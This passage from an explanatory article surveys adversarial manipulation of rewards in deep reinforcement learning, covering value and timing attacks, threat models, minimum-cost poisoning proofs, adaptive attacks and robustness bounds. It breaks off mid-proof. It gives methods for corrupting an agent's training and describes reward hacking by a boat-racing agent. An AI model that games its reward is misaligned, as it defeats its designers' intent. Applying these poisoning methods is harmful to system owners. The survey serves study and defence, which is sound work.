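# Adversarial manipulation of reward signals in deep reinforcement learning

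## How an agent learns from rewards and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards in future. The sequence of rewards it receives while learning is its reward stream. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which let the agent work from raw inputs such as camera images. Adversarial manipulation of reward signals is the deliberate corruption of the reward stream by someone who wants the agent to learn badly, or to learn something its owner did not intend.

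The owner of a learning system rarely controls every source of its rewards. Recommender systems get rewards from clicks and purchases, which users can fake. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical chatbot that compliments a user and uses the sentiment of the reply as its reward. A hostile user replies angrily, and the chatbot learns to associate the compliment with a low reward. Robots often compute rewards from sensor readings, and an intruder may be able to tamper with the sensors or the software that processes their readings.

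### States, actions, policies and return

The usual model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, and receives a reward together with the next state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Learning means changing the policy so that it earns more over time. Most methods count a later reward for less than an immediate one: with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t is

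Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives a small example with three squares in a column and an exit at each end. Leaving by the lower exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move, including leaving by the upper exit, earns 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks down from the top square needs three moves to exit, so its return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. From the middle square the return is 0.9, and from the bottom square it is 1. These returns are the Q-values of moving down from each square. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards.

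An agent that does not know the layout has to estimate its Q-values. Q-learning keeps them in a table and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η is the learning rate. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), adds the reward just received to the table's discounted estimate of future reward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries one at random. Suppose every entry starts at zero and η is 1. The first episode (one run from start to exit) that ends at the lower exit changes only the entry for moving down from the bottom square, which becomes 1. A second raises the middle square's entry to 0.9, and a third raises the top square's to 0.81, so the reward takes three episodes to reach the entry for the agent's first decision.

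Suppose an attacker changes each reward of 1 to −1. The entry for moving down from the bottom square falls to −1, while the entry for moving up from there stays at 0, so the maximum in the middle square's target is 0. No positive value passes back up the column, and the agent never learns to head for the rewarded exit. The attacker needs to alter only one number per episode to cause this. This is a value attack, which changes the size or sign of rewards. The literature usually calls it reward poisoning when it happens during training.

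A timing attack delays, reorders or drops rewards without changing their values. Suppose the agent has already learned the column correctly, and the attacker delays a reward of 1 by one step. The episode has ended by then, so the reward arrives with the first move of the next one. If the agent randomly tries the upper exit on that move, the entry for moving up from the top square rises to 1, above the 0.81 for moving down, and the agent's best-rated move from that square now leads through the exit that gives no reward. With η at 1, the next correctly timed reward for the same move would erase the error, so an attacker who wants lasting damage has to keep interfering.

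### How deep learners use a reward

A table is hopeless when the state is a screen full of pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network that takes in the screen and puts out one Q-value per action, a design they named the deep Q-network, or DQN. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the one-step target,

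(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²,

where θ stands for the network's parameters and θ⁻ for an earlier copy that stays fixed while the update runs. The reward enters in one place only. If an attacker adds 0.5 to r, the target rises by exactly 0.5. The error then spreads in two ways: backwards, because the estimate for this state feeds the targets of the states before it, and sideways, because a change to shared parameters also moves the estimates for states that look similar.

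DQN stores each transition, the record (s, a, r, s′), in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so a corrupted reward continues to affect training long after the attack ends. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 transitions for each update. If the agent makes one update for every transition it stores, as in their pseudocode, it will sample a transition that enters a full buffer about 32 times on average before discarding it.

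Because scores differ so much between Atari games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 when training the same system. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that such clipping limits the scale of the error but introduces a bias. Clipping also happens to cap what an attacker can gain by inflating a reward before it is clipped, though it doesn't protect against an attacker who flips the reward's sign.

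Policy-gradient methods skip the Q-values and adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, plays out an episode and then changes the parameters in proportion to

Σₖ (Gₖ − b(sₖ)) ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ),

leaving aside an extra discount factor that many implementations drop. The gradient term points in the direction that makes action aₖ more likely, and the bracket decides how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. The baseline b is an estimate of the usual return from that state, and subtracting it reduces noise. A single reward now counts towards the return of every action that came before it in the episode. In the column, with the baseline at zero, a final reward flipped to −1 gives the three downward moves returns of −0.81, −0.9 and −1, so one update makes all of them less likely. In the Q-learning example the same flipped reward lowered only the entry for the last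 move, because the maximum in the middle square's target passed over it.

Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas, and the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) counts them among the most suitable model-free methods (methods that do not learn a model of the environment) for control problems. Its examples include proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that many attack experiments use as a victim. One component, the actor, is the policy. The other, the critic, learns a value V(s), the expected return from a state. In the basic version both learn from the same error,

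δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which measures how much better a step went than the critic expected. A false reward pushes the actor at once and also distorts the critic, whose mistakes then colour the scores of later, honest steps. Many implementations blend the errors of successive steps, weighting the error k steps ahead by (γλ)ᵏ. The setting λ fixes how far back a reward's influence reaches: at λ = 0 it touches only the action it arrived with, while with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 it still carries about 54% of its weight ten steps earlier.

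REINFORCE and the basic actor-critic method are on-policy, so they learn from what the current policy has just done and keep no long-lived buffer. They therefore use a corrupted reward directly in fewer updates than a DQN does, but its effect on the parameters remains.

### From the environment to the parameter update

When a car learns to stay in its lane, for example, a camera and a positioning unit record its position, a program estimates its distance from the centre of the lane, and a formula turns that distance into a reward. The operating software decides when each of these tasks runs. The learner attaches the reward to a transition, may clip or store it, and computes a target or an error, which it uses to update its parameters.

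An attacker can change the reward at any point before the update by painting false lane markings, tampering with the program that scores the position, intercepting the number on its way to the learner, or editing the buffer. Where people supply the feedback, the attacker may need no technical access, because anyone who rates the agent's behaviour can give false ratings.

An attacker can delay a reward after it is generated and before the learner attaches it to a transition. Most algorithms assume synchrony, meaning that the reward arriving with a transition is the one that transition earned. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) exploit this assumption in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They suppose that an intruder has taken over the scheduler, the component that decides which task runs when, and note that ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, lets users replace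 its scheduler with few security checks. The intruder can read the learner's memory but cannot write to it, and can delay a reward only for a limited number of steps.

A late reward affects the learner in the same way as a wrong one. If a step's reward should have been 0 and a held-back 1 arrives in its place, the effect on that update is the same as adding 1. A timing attack is therefore a value attack limited to rewards that the agent has recently earned. This limit helps the attacker avoid detection, because a filter that looks for impossible values will find none.

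Two harmless kinds of delay can be mistaken for an attack that delays rewards. The first is the delay between an action and its consequences. In an Atari game, the points for a good move may come thousands of steps later, but the learner receives them when the game awards them and pairs them with the right transition. The second is ordinary lag in real systems. Liotet (2023) argues in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* that delay is inherent in sequential problems, and separates delays in observing the state, carrying out an action and collecting the reward. An engineer who sees rewards arriving late may therefore blame ordinary lag and miss an attack.

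### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies when an attacker can act, what the attacker knows and wants, and how much the attacker can interfere. Results on reward attacks mean little without a threat model, because a learner that withstands one attacker may fail against another with slightly more access.

Falsifying rewards usually affects an agent's behavior only while the agent is still learning. Once learning has stopped, a DQN chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a; θ) for the current state. This rule doesn't use the reward, so falsifying rewards from then on changes the owner's records but not the agent's behavior. Attackers of a deployed, fixed policy therefore have to manipulate something else, typically the agent's observations, for instance by altering a few pixels in a frame. However, some deployed systems keep learning, so false rewards can still affect them.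 Some policies also take past rewards as an input, so a false reward can change their next action even when their parameters are frozen.

That may be part of the reason relatively few papers study reward attacks. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether they disturb the state, the action, the reward or the model, and find that most of the literature concerns attacks on the state.

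Papers differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues study a white-box attacker who knows the environment and the learning algorithm and sees the current Q-table, everything except future random draws. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) assumes a black-box attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment behaves, sees only the current state, action and reward, and lacks the memory to learn from the past. Knowing more lets an attacker choose when to interfere. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, the simulated attacker waits until the agent's estimated value passes a threshold, then flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it, which punishes the agent for doing well.

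The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are not always reliable. Wu and colleagues list the timing attack of Sarkar and colleagues as black-box, although its attacker reads the learner's Q-function at every step, which makes it white-box in the ordinary sense. A black-box attacker can also sometimes learn about an environment it doesn't know at first. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates the environment and then plans its attack against that estimate, though the paper's formal guarantees cover only the white-box case.

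Researchers measure an attacker's budget in different ways. Zhang and colleagues cap the change to any single reward. Xu and colleagues measure the number of altered steps and the largest change, and in their experiments they also limit the total change within an episode. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the absolute change over the whole of training. The natural limit for a timing attack is the longest permitted delay. The same attack can look small on one measure and large on another, so a claim that an attack needs only a small budget should state the measure used. For example, changing 1,000 rewards by 0.1 each and changing ten rewards by 10 each both give a total change of 100, but a monitor that looks for outliers would catch only the second, and an auditor who checks a random one per cent of steps would probably catch only the first.

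An untargeted attacker wants the agent to perform badly and does not care how, while a targeted attacker wants it to follow a particular target policy. Zhang and colleagues define a target policy as a set of acceptable actions for each state, with every action acceptable in states that do not interest the attacker. Their running example is a corridor of five squares with a goal at the right-hand end, where the attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost square. Targeted attacks are usually harder, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that for some pairs of environment and target policy, no attack can succeed by changing the rewards only a little.

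### Outside attackers and reward hacking

An agent can also receive misleading rewards when nobody is attacking it. The standard example is a boat-racing agent that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. This is called reward hacking. The designers wrote a reward that did not match their intentions, and the agent found the mismatch as it searched for reward. In an attack, a third party creates the mismatch, chooses where it occurs, and may move it as the agent learns. Better reward design would have helped the boat-racing agent, but it does not stop an attacker from altering rewards after a well-designed function has computed them.

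*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal account of reward corruption that covers any cause. Each state s has a true reward R(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes, C(s, R(s)). In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The agent sees only the observed rewards, but its success is measured by regret, the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy.

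Their first theorem shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. If the first world has true reward R(s), between 0 and 1, the mirror world has true reward 1 − R(s) and a corruption function that makes the observed rewards match those in the first. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, but its true rewards in the two always add up to the number of steps, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. In the shower example, the robot cannot tell from its rewards alone whether the reward is wrong in the shower or everywhere else.

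The theorem holds whether a bug or an attacker causes the corruption, so any safety guarantee has to assume a limit on the corruption or another source of information. Attack budgets provide such a limit. The formalism fits attackers less well because its corruption function depends only on the state and the true reward, while a capable attacker also reacts to what the learner has learned so far. Zhang and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues both address this by treating the attack as a separate decision problem whose state includes the learner's current Q-values.

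## What proofs say about the cost of changing an agent's best policy

An attacker with a target policy has to decide which rewards to change and by how much. For environments with a manageable number of states, several groups have worked out the smallest changes that make the target policy optimal. They proved that an attacker who may change any reward by any amount can almost always succeed, and that the size of the changes needed depends mainly on how much worse the target policy was to begin with. A strict enough cap on each change stops the attack, but researchers have proved this only for very small caps.

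### The minimum-cost attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form of the problem and then build a defence on it. Let R be the true reward function, R̂ the falsified one and π† the target policy. The attacker solves:

minimize ‖R̂ − R‖₂

subject to ρ(π†, R̂) ≥ ρ(π, R̂) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

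A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. The cost ‖R̂ − R‖₂ is the Euclidean distance between the two reward functions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each state-action pair's reward. The score ρ is the policy's expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, which keeps it on the scale of a single reward. Without the margin ε, the target policy could tie with another policy, and the learner might choose that one instead.

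Written this way, the problem has one constraint for every policy other than the target, which is too many to check in all but tiny environments. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) prove in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that the attacker needs to check only the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ policies, and this result reduces the number of constraints from 1,048,575 to 30, three for each state.

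Suppose the target policy scores at least ε higher than each of its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. The target is then optimal, because any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing its action in one state. If a rival differs from the target in several states, then in at least one of them, switching back to the target action does not lower the rival's score. This follows from the same fact about single-action changes, applied to a smaller problem in which each state offers only the rival's action and the target's. Repeating the switch until one difference remains produces a neighbour that scores at least as high as the original rival. Since this neighbour trails the target by at least ε, so does the rival.

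The remaining constraints are linear in the rewards. A policy's score is the sum over states of μ(s)R̂(s, π(s)), where μ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted. Falsifying rewards does not change where actions lead, so the attacker can compute every μ(s) in advance. Minimizing a Euclidean distance under linear constraints is a convex problem, so standard software can find the global optimum. In tests by Rakhsha and colleagues, solving the problem for an environment with 100 states took less than a second.

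### Why a solution nearly always exists

Suppose the attacker lowers the reward for taking some non-target action a in state s by an amount x. The target policy never takes that action there, so its score stays the same. Only one neighbour takes it, and that neighbour's score falls by μ(s)x. The attacker can therefore deal with the neighbours one at a time, lowering each non-target reward by

χ(s, a) = (neighbour's score − target's score + ε) / μ(s),

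or leaving it alone if this number is negative. If a neighbour leads the target by 0.02, the margin is 0.01 and the neighbour spends a tenth of its time in the state concerned, the reward has to fall by 0.3.

The recipe fails only if μ(s) is zero. Rakhsha and colleagues rule this out by assuming an ergodic environment, where the agent keeps visiting every state whatever policy it follows. The column of three squares in the previous section is not ergodic, because an agent that starts at the top and leaves by the upper exit never sees the lower squares. Two policies that both take that exit and differ only in the lower squares score the same under every reward function, so neither can beat the other by a margin. This obstacle is mostly technical, since an attacker has little reason to care about states the agent never reaches. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem,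 Singla and colleagues (2022) drop the margin requirement for those states.

A different proof avoids the assumption altogether. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study a learner that estimates the environment from a fixed dataset and then computes the best policy for its estimate. They ask for a margin between Q-values in each state instead of a margin between scores. Every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, which the attacker can recover from

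R̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].

The attacker can choose any table of Q-values in which the target action has the highest value in each state, then calculate the rewards that produce it. Setting the Q-values of the target actions to ε and all others to 0 gives rewards of (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, every target action has a reward of 0.01 and every other action has a reward of −0.09. This attack is crude because it discards the true rewards, but it proves that some attack exists for every target policy, provided the dataset contains each state-action pair at least once.

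An attacker who can alter only the transitions cannot always make a chosen policy optimal. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that if every action gives the same reward in every state, changing the transitions cannot make one policy better than another.

### An example with two actions

For example, an environment might have one state and two actions, with true rewards of 1 and 0.6. An attacker who wants the agent to prefer the second action by a margin of 0.1 must shift the difference between the rewards by 0.5, because the second action starts 0.4 behind. Changing only one of the rewards gives a change with a Euclidean norm of 0.5. Splitting the change equally lowers the first reward to 0.75 and raises the second to 0.85, for a norm of √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. This is the smallest change that works, because squaring penalizes one large change more than two small ones.

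Banihashem and colleagues give a general rule for environments in which actions do not affect the next state. The attacker lowers every competing reward above a threshold to that threshold, and raises the target's reward to just above it. If the example had a third action worth 0.9, the threshold would be 0.8. The two competitors would drop to 0.8 and the target would rise to 0.9, at a cost of about 0.37. A third action worth 0.7 would be below the old threshold of 0.75, so the attacker could leave it unchanged.

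Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the minimum cost of an attack is at most ‖χ‖, the combined size of the reductions in the recipe above, and at least α/2 times the largest reduction. The number α measures how much the consequences of different state-action pairs overlap, and it equals 1 when all pairs lead to the same next states. In the one-state example, χ is 0.5, so the minimum cost must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and the actual value falls in that range. The lower bound is less useful in other environments. If two actions lead with certainty to different states, α is 0, so the lower bound is also 0.

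### Attacking an agent while it learns

These costs count each state-action pair once, which is appropriate for an attacker who edits the reward function before training starts. An attacker who intercepts rewards during training incurs a cost at every step where the reward needs changing, which can reverse the ranking of attacks by total cost.

Suppose the agent in the two-action example takes 10,000 steps and soon learns to prefer the target action, so that it takes the other action only 100 times. The split attack changes every reward by 0.25, for a total change of 2,500. An attacker who leaves the target action alone and lowers the other reward from 1 to 0.5 changes only 100 rewards, for a total of 50. This second attack makes a larger change each time it alters a reward, but its total is 50 times smaller, and the difference grows as training continues.

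Rakhsha and colleagues turn this into a theorem. The attacker feeds the learner rewards from a falsified environment in which the target policy is optimal and the rewards for following it are unchanged. A learner with a good regret guarantee will rarely depart from the target policy, because every departure is a mistake in that environment. The expected number of departures is at most a constant times (regret + a fixed term)/ε. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, both the share of steps off target and the average change to the reward per step shrink towards zero. The attacker needs to know the environment but not the learning algorithm. The same regret guarantee that makes an algorithm attractive to its owner also lets an attacker mislead it with small average changes to the reward, since a learner that finds the best policy quickly also finds the attacker's policy quickly.

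They tested this on a chain of four states, using UCRL, a learner with such a guarantee. The attack that did not change the target policy's rewards kept the learner on that policy at a falling average cost, while the cumulative cost of the unrestricted attack grew linearly. An extended version of the paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), carries the results over from average reward to discounted reward, and so to learners such as Q-learning. Instead of regret, it counts the steps on which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take.

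### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

Some changes to the rewards, however large, don't affect which policy is best. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies every policy's return by that number and so ranks the policies in the same order.

A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which engineers use to speed up learning. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

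R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The last term vanishes, either because the powers of γ shrink to 0 or because the path ends in a terminal state, where the potential must be 0. So shaping lowers the return from s₀ by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. All the Q-values in a state fall by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

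If the potentials in the column of three squares are the best possible returns, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom, the reward for leaving by the lower exit drops from 1 to 0. The other two downward moves still give a reward of 0, and moving up gives −0.81 from the top, −0.171 from the middle and −0.19 from the bottom. The agent's best policy is still to walk down, though an auditor who noticed that the only positive reward had vanished might well suspect an attack.

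In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping, so it doesn't change the best policy. But the constant can change the best policy in a task with a terminal state, such as the column. If 1 is added to every reward there, walking down from the top and leaving returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, whereas wandering between the squares forever returns 10.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove exactly which changes preserve the set of optimal policies. A new reward function R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ of the states satisfies

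E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality precisely for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ plays the part of the new best return from each state. One may choose it freely and then set the rewards so that the old best actions achieve it and all others fall short by any amount. In the two-action example, lowering the second reward from 0.6 to −1,000 therefore changes nothing, while raising it by 0.41, to 1.01, changes the best policy.

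Ma and colleagues compare an attack with reward shaping that changes the data by the same amount. Their environment has two states, and the agent earns 1 for staying where it is and 0 for moving to the other state. The dataset holds one record of each state-action pair, four in all. The smallest attack with a margin of 1 swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1, and the learner switches from always staying to always moving. Shaping the same data, with the best return from each state as its potential, changes the reward to 0 for staying and −1 for moving, and the learner still always stays. Both edits change four rewards by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of 2, so a monitor that measures only the size of a change could not distinguish them.

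Such changes may still be unsafe, though, because the theorem concerns only the best policy, which a learner may never reach. Shaping also changes how fast an agent learns. In the two-state example, value iteration, a standard planning method, converged in a single pass on the shaped data and took much longer on the original. An attacker could presumably choose potentials that slow learning down. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often miss the global optimum, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

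### Policy teaching

The mathematics also applies when the person changing the rewards isn't hostile. In policy teaching, a designer with legitimate control over the rewards adjusts them at the lowest cost so that the agent adopts a policy the designer wants. If the designer specifies a single policy, this is the same problem as the minimum-cost attack.

Often a designer only wants to rule out some actions rather than teach one particular policy. Banihashem and colleagues call this admissible policy teaching. The designer tries to change the rewards as little as possible while getting the agent to avoid forbidden actions in certain states and perform well by the original rewards. Accepting more policies can never make the best solution worse, but it makes that solution much harder to find, because the number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states and each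 policy has its own reward function that requires the least change.

The problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Approximate answers are also hard to find. Even if the designer ignores performance and cares only about the size of the change, no fast algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of √((|S||A|)^(1−p)) of the smallest possible, for any fixed p between 0 and 1, unless P = NP, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 400 state-action pairs and p close to 0, this factor is nearly 20.

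The same result applies to an attacker who would accept any of a large set of bad policies, but it offers little protection, because the attacker can pick one bad policy, solve the easy problem for that policy and accept a higher cost than necessary. Hardness results also describe the worst case, and Banihashem and colleagues give a local search method that finds workable solutions in their simulations. When actions do not affect the next state, the problem is no longer hard, and the lowest-cost admissible policy to teach is the one that takes the admissible action with the highest reward in each state.

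### Budgets too small for any attack

All these attackers could change a reward by any amount. Zhang and colleagues limit the change at each step to Δ and ask when a Q-learning agent is safe. An attacker who adds Δ to every reward forever raises each Q-value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ). They prove that no strategy can keep the learned Q-values further than Δ/(1 − γ) from the true ones in the long run, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

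To overturn a preference, the attacker has to push one Q-value down and another up until they cross. In each state, measure how far the best target action lies below the best action overall, and let g be the largest such gap. The attack is impossible if

Δ < Δ₂ = (1 − γ)g/2.

A stricter version of the condition uses the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions across all states. Below this threshold, Δ₁, the agent eventually learns the true optimal policy despite the attack.

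They also construct an attack that is certain to work if

Δ > Δ₃ = (1 + γ)g/2.

In the corridor example from the previous section, each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal adds 1, and γ is 0.9. From the leftmost square, the discounted return is about 0.385 for heading straight to the goal and about 0.247 for hitting the wall once first, as the attacker wants. The gap of 0.139 gives Δ₂ = 0.0069 and Δ₃ = 0.132.

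Between the two thresholds, the theorems don't establish whether an attack can succeed. This range is wide, because the upper threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, a factor of 19 in this example and 199 at γ = 0.99. Attacks can succeed below the upper threshold, which is 0.132 here. Suppose the attacker raises the reward for hitting the wall by 0.11 and lowers the reward for every step to the right by the same amount. Hitting the wall now gives a reward of 0.01 each time, which is worth 0.1 if the agent does it forever, while heading for the goal from the leftmost square is worth only about 0.007. The target policy is therefore the better one. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, attacks succeeded even at 0.1, although their simulated learner kept its learning rate fixed, which the theorem does not allow.

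The lower threshold is the one that matters to a defender, and it is a reason to design rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't help, because it raises the threshold tenfold but leaves it the same size relative to the rewards. The threshold falls quickly as the agent looks further ahead. At γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 protects the agent only against changes smaller than 0.0005.

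### Adapting to the learner

Zhang and colleagues distinguish non-adaptive attacks, which depend only on what the agent has just done, from adaptive attacks, which also depend on its current Q-values. The attack behind Δ₃ is non-adaptive and can be extremely slow. It makes the target policy optimal, but the learner still has to discover this. A learner that explores by occasional random moves may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states to try every action in every state.

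In their fast adaptive attack, the attacker reads the agent's Q-table and computes a reward that, in a single update, raises a chosen action's value above the others or lowers an unwanted action's value below them. The attacker starts with the target state farthest from the agent's starting point, uses false rewards to lead the agent there, and sets the agent's preferred action in that state. It then moves on to the next-farthest target state, while avoiding changes to the preferences it has already set. In grid-like environments, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided that the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of that number.

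The adaptive attack is fast only if the attacker can change rewards by as much as the calculation requires. In the corridor, this meant a cap of 1, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. With that cap, the learner's Q-table disagreed with the target policy for an average of about 30 steps out of 100,000, compared with about 9,430 under the non-adaptive attack, which had a cap of 0.2. Much of this difference comes from the larger cap, because when Zhang and colleagues reduced the cap to 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. A monitor that rejects large rewards would therefore prevent the fast attacks in the corridor, but not all attacks.

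Adapting rewards to the learner is also useful to well-meaning designers. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) presents a method in which a teacher who knows the optimal policy keeps adjusting the rewards to the learner's current policy, so that the learner converges to good behaviour sooner.

### When the learner generalizes

The proofs that an attack always exists assume that the attacker can change each state-action pair's reward separately. This may not be possible when the learner generalizes from one pair to another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of features describes each state-action pair and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features.

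A toy case with one feature shows how an attacker can be forced to keep falsifying rewards forever. Suppose the learner assumes that every reward is θ times the feature, that the feature is 1 for the best action and 0.5 for the target action, and that the true θ is 1. The target action looks better only if θ is negative, but then its own reward must look negative too. The attacker would have to falsify the reward every time the agent took the target action, so the total change to the rewards would grow without limit. If each action had a separate parameter, the attacker could have lowered only the best action's reward.

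The paper's theorem generalizes this result. The attacker looks for new parameters that leave the target policy's rewards unchanged and give its actions the largest possible lead, ε*, in every state the policy visits. If ε* is positive, an attack exists whose total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If ε* is zero or negative, the cost of any successful attack on at least some standard learners grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The paper calls such environments intrinsically robust because the protection comes from the environment and its features, not from a special algorithm. An attacker with a large enough budget could still succeed.

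To test the theory on nonlinear tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained networks to produce approximately linear descriptions of three simulated control problems: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. For each problem they collected 100 descriptions that were vulnerable according to the theory and 100 that were robust. The victim adopted the attacker's policy in 97 to 100 per cent of the vulnerable cases, and the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent of the robust ones. These predictions are good, but they apply to the learned descriptions, and the researchers state that no guarantee need hold for the original environment. Different training runs on the same task produced different descriptions, some vulnerable and others robust, so an owner cannot conclude from a robust description that the task itself is safe.

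### What the theorems leave open for neural networks

Most of these results assume an attacker who knows the environment, a finite list of states, and a learner that reliably finds the best policy for the rewards it receives. However, Ma and colleagues also attack a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with continuous states, by falsifying recorded rewards. The attacker's choice of target policy is limited because the controller can only produce policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost. In a simulation, changes spread over 400 rewards sent a vehicle to a different destination. The changes had a Euclidean norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves.

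The assumption about the learner is harder to drop. The online theorems use a bound on the learner's regret to bound the attacker's cost, but deep learners such as DQN and PPO have no comparable regret bound in general. An attack that makes the target policy optimal may therefore fail, because the network may never find that policy. A network may also learn a bad policy from rewards under which the original policy is still the best, so an owner cannot rely on the safe thresholds either. Those thresholds also depend on the gaps between true Q-values, which the owner of a deep learner does not know and which are likely to be close to zero somewhere in an environment with millions of states.

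Shared parameters could help or hinder the attacker. A network that fits each reward almost independently would behave like a table, for which attacks always exist, while one that generalizes strongly might resist some targets, as the one-feature learner does. No theorem here shows which case applies to a given network. The attacks that Xu and colleagues ran against DQN, PPO and other deep learners don't rely on these assumptions about the learner, and they aim for poor performance rather than a chosen policy.

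## What proofs say about protecting a learner

Everitt and colleagues proved that a learner can guarantee very little if it must allow for every possible corruption of its rewards. Stronger guarantees require an assumption about the attacker. Researchers have assumed that the attacker can tamper with only a small share of training episodes, that the total corruption is small compared with the length of training, or that the attacker changes the rewards no more than the attack requires. Many of these guarantees are loose, and none holds if the attacker violates its assumption.

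### An attacker who controls some of the episodes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, used a model of contamination from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are false. The attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and may interfere in at most a fraction ε of the training episodes. In those episodes, the attacker sees each action and its result and can replace the reward and the next state with anything. In most earlier work, the attacker had to choose the false rewards before an episode began, so a learner could gain some protection by choosing its actions at random. Randomness helps much less when the attacker sees the action first.

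Even with unlimited data, no algorithm can fully overcome such an attacker. For every algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to find a policy whose return is within

ε / (2(1 − γ))

of the best. The proof uses two environments that the attacker can make look the same. In both, the agent makes one choice and then stays for ever either in a state that pays 1 at every step or in a state that pays 0. Action B leads to each state with probability 1/2. Action A leads to the paying state with probability (1 − ε)/2 in the first environment and (1 + ε)/2 in the second, so B is the better choice in the first and A in the second.

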